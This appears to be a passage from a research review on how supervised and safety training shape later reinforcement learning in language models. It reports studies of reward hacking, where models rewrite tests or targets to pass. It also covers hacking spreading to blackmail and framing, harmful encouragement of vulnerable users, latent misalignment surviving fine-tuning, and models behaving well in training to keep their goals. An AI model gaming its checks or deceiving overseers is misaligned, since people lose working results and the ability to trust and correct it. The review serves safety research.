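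Kang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), found that checkpoints with higher scores after supervised training can produce weaker final models after identical reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out examples and the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts were better predictors. The second predictor makes sense if reinforcement learning can build only on solutions the model sometimes produces. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some checkpoints could carry out every separate step of a task reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and they failed to improve. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps was enough to allow large gains.

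More supervised training can still help later reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the highest accuracy that a 7-billion-weight model could reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. This estimate was highest when reinforcement learning began after supervised training had levelled off or had slightly overfitted. Kang and colleagues' warning may therefore apply mainly to models that have overfitted more heavily, as Ding and colleagues suggest.

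Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, use a simplified model to show why a good start helps. Their learner earns a reward only if it makes $T$ correct decisions in a row, so if each decision is correct with probability $P$, it earns a reward with probability $P^T$. For six decisions, that is 1.6% at $P = 0.5$ and 53% at $P = 0.9$, so rewards are rare until the learner can mostly do the task. A longer supervised stage shortened the period of rare rewards. It also lowered the error that remained after unlimited reinforcement learning, so in this model, running the last stage for longer doesn't erase the difference. This result assumes that the overall size of the weights stays fixed and that the learning rate is always the best available.

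### A few cheating examples

Reward hacking is closer to a disposition than mathematical accuracy is, and a small amount of it in earlier training can have a large effect. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model worked with two files, one for its solution and one for the test, and could cheat by rewriting the problem or the test. The researchers collected worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept all 15,599 examples that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these were hacks.

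Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The resistant models then received supervised training on the examples before reinforcement learning. Their hacking rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, so a behavioural test at that point would have shown almost nothing wrong, but several began hacking within about 100 steps. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after the same preparation, so the examples made hacking possible but didn't guarantee it.

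The main comparison does not isolate the effect of the hacks, because the supervised stage also taught the models a great deal about the task. A second experiment kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share that were hacks. Hacking began earlier when that share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. In two of the three models, it also levelled off at a higher rate with the larger shares, while in the third it levelled off at about 80% for every share.

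This growth from almost nothing seems to conflict with the three-answer example, in which hacks needed a majority. The two may be consistent if hacks need a majority only on individual problems. If a model can't solve a hard problem, a hack may be the only answer that earns any reward, even if hacks are rare overall. Shared weights could then spread hacking to problems the model can solve. Khalifa and colleagues did find that some models abandoned correct solutions for hacks, and that hacking spread to ordinary programming tests.

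Earlier training may also determine which of several equally rewarded hacks a model adopts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, cheated almost entirely by changing the test so that it always passed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone and changed the target number instead. The models also differ in size, so this evidence is only suggestive.

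### Safety training as a filter

The same mechanism can preserve good behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train models on conversations with simulated users, half of whom wanted approval for bad decisions or for their own political views. Another model rewarded each answer according to how satisfied the user would be. The trained models could earn high rewards by encouraging harmful behaviour or by safer means, such as asking the user questions.

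When trained to act as life coaches, two models with seven billion weights and no safety training learned to encourage harmful behaviour in vulnerable users. Chat versions of the same models, with safety training, mostly didn't. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that safety training makes harmful answers so rare that reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. The same last stage of training therefore led to different dispositions, which fits the case for history, although the chat models had learned much besides safety. The protection also depended on the setting. Larger chat models resisted better than smaller ones as life coaches but did worse when they gave general advice or discussed politics.

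A model's initial behaviour didn't predict how strong the filter was. At the start of training, none of the chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights singled out vulnerable users for harmful encouragement. Halfway through, the 4-billion-weight model began to do so, and it ended up worse than two smaller models.

### Does hacking spread to other behaviour?

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B by GRPO on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and gave the model instructions that mentioned possible hacks. Runs that learned to hack did so nearly all the time by the end of training. They also became more misaligned in other evaluations, which included chances to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and to frame a colleague for a legal violation. Runs that never learned to hack did not become more misaligned.

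The extent to which hacking led to broader misalignment depended on what the model had learned beforehand. In a second group of runs, the model first read about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. It then described hacking favourably and kept this view when challenged, so the researchers hoped that hacking would no longer lead to broader misalignment. But these runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking runs without the documents. Telling the model in its instructions during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.

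This is stronger evidence about dispositions than the mathematics results. Both groups had the same reinforcement learning and hacked at nearly the same final rate, yet they behaved differently elsewhere, and several runs per group make a chance result unlikely. The documents had already raised misalignment somewhat on the blackmail test, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out. However, the experiment changed the content of earlier training and not just its order, so the result is consistent with the all-data view. It is also a reason not to judge an early intervention by what a model says straight afterwards, since the effect on later learning was in the opposite direction.

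### Can later training remove it?

More reinforcement learning with the same checker can't be relied on to remove hacking. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of such training can't be used to tell which accepted answers are hacks, so no correction based on that record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. When they audited some accepted answers to check whether they were really correct, a correction based on the audits reduced hacking and increased correct answers, including in a language model. In those experiments, at least, the habit could still be changed once training had the information to oppose it.

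Safety training by reinforcement learning is also limited because it can penalize only what the model does during training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.4% of its answers to the safety training prompts. If it gives eight answers per prompt, about 97% of the groups of eight contain no bad answer, so most updates do nothing to discourage misbehavior. If the model misbehaves only in programming tasks and the safety prompts are ordinary conversations, there may be nothing to penalize at all. A capable model might also deliberately behave well in training to preserve its present goals, though this concern is more speculative.

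In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training removes broad misalignment, though they used supervised fine-tuning at both stages. They first made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When instructed to answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code training, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Like the faster relearning after supervised reversals, this is a latent trace of a disposition, left after training that seemed to have removed the behaviour.

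The trace was small, at about one answer in 240, and most of it came from two of the eight questions. Mixing the two kinds of data left a much larger one. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest harmless conversations, GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instructions. The amounts of data weren't matched, but the comparison suggests that ending on good data removes much more of a bad disposition than diluting the bad data does. Dubiński and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show how much of a habit would survive if the model had learned it from its own rewarded answers.
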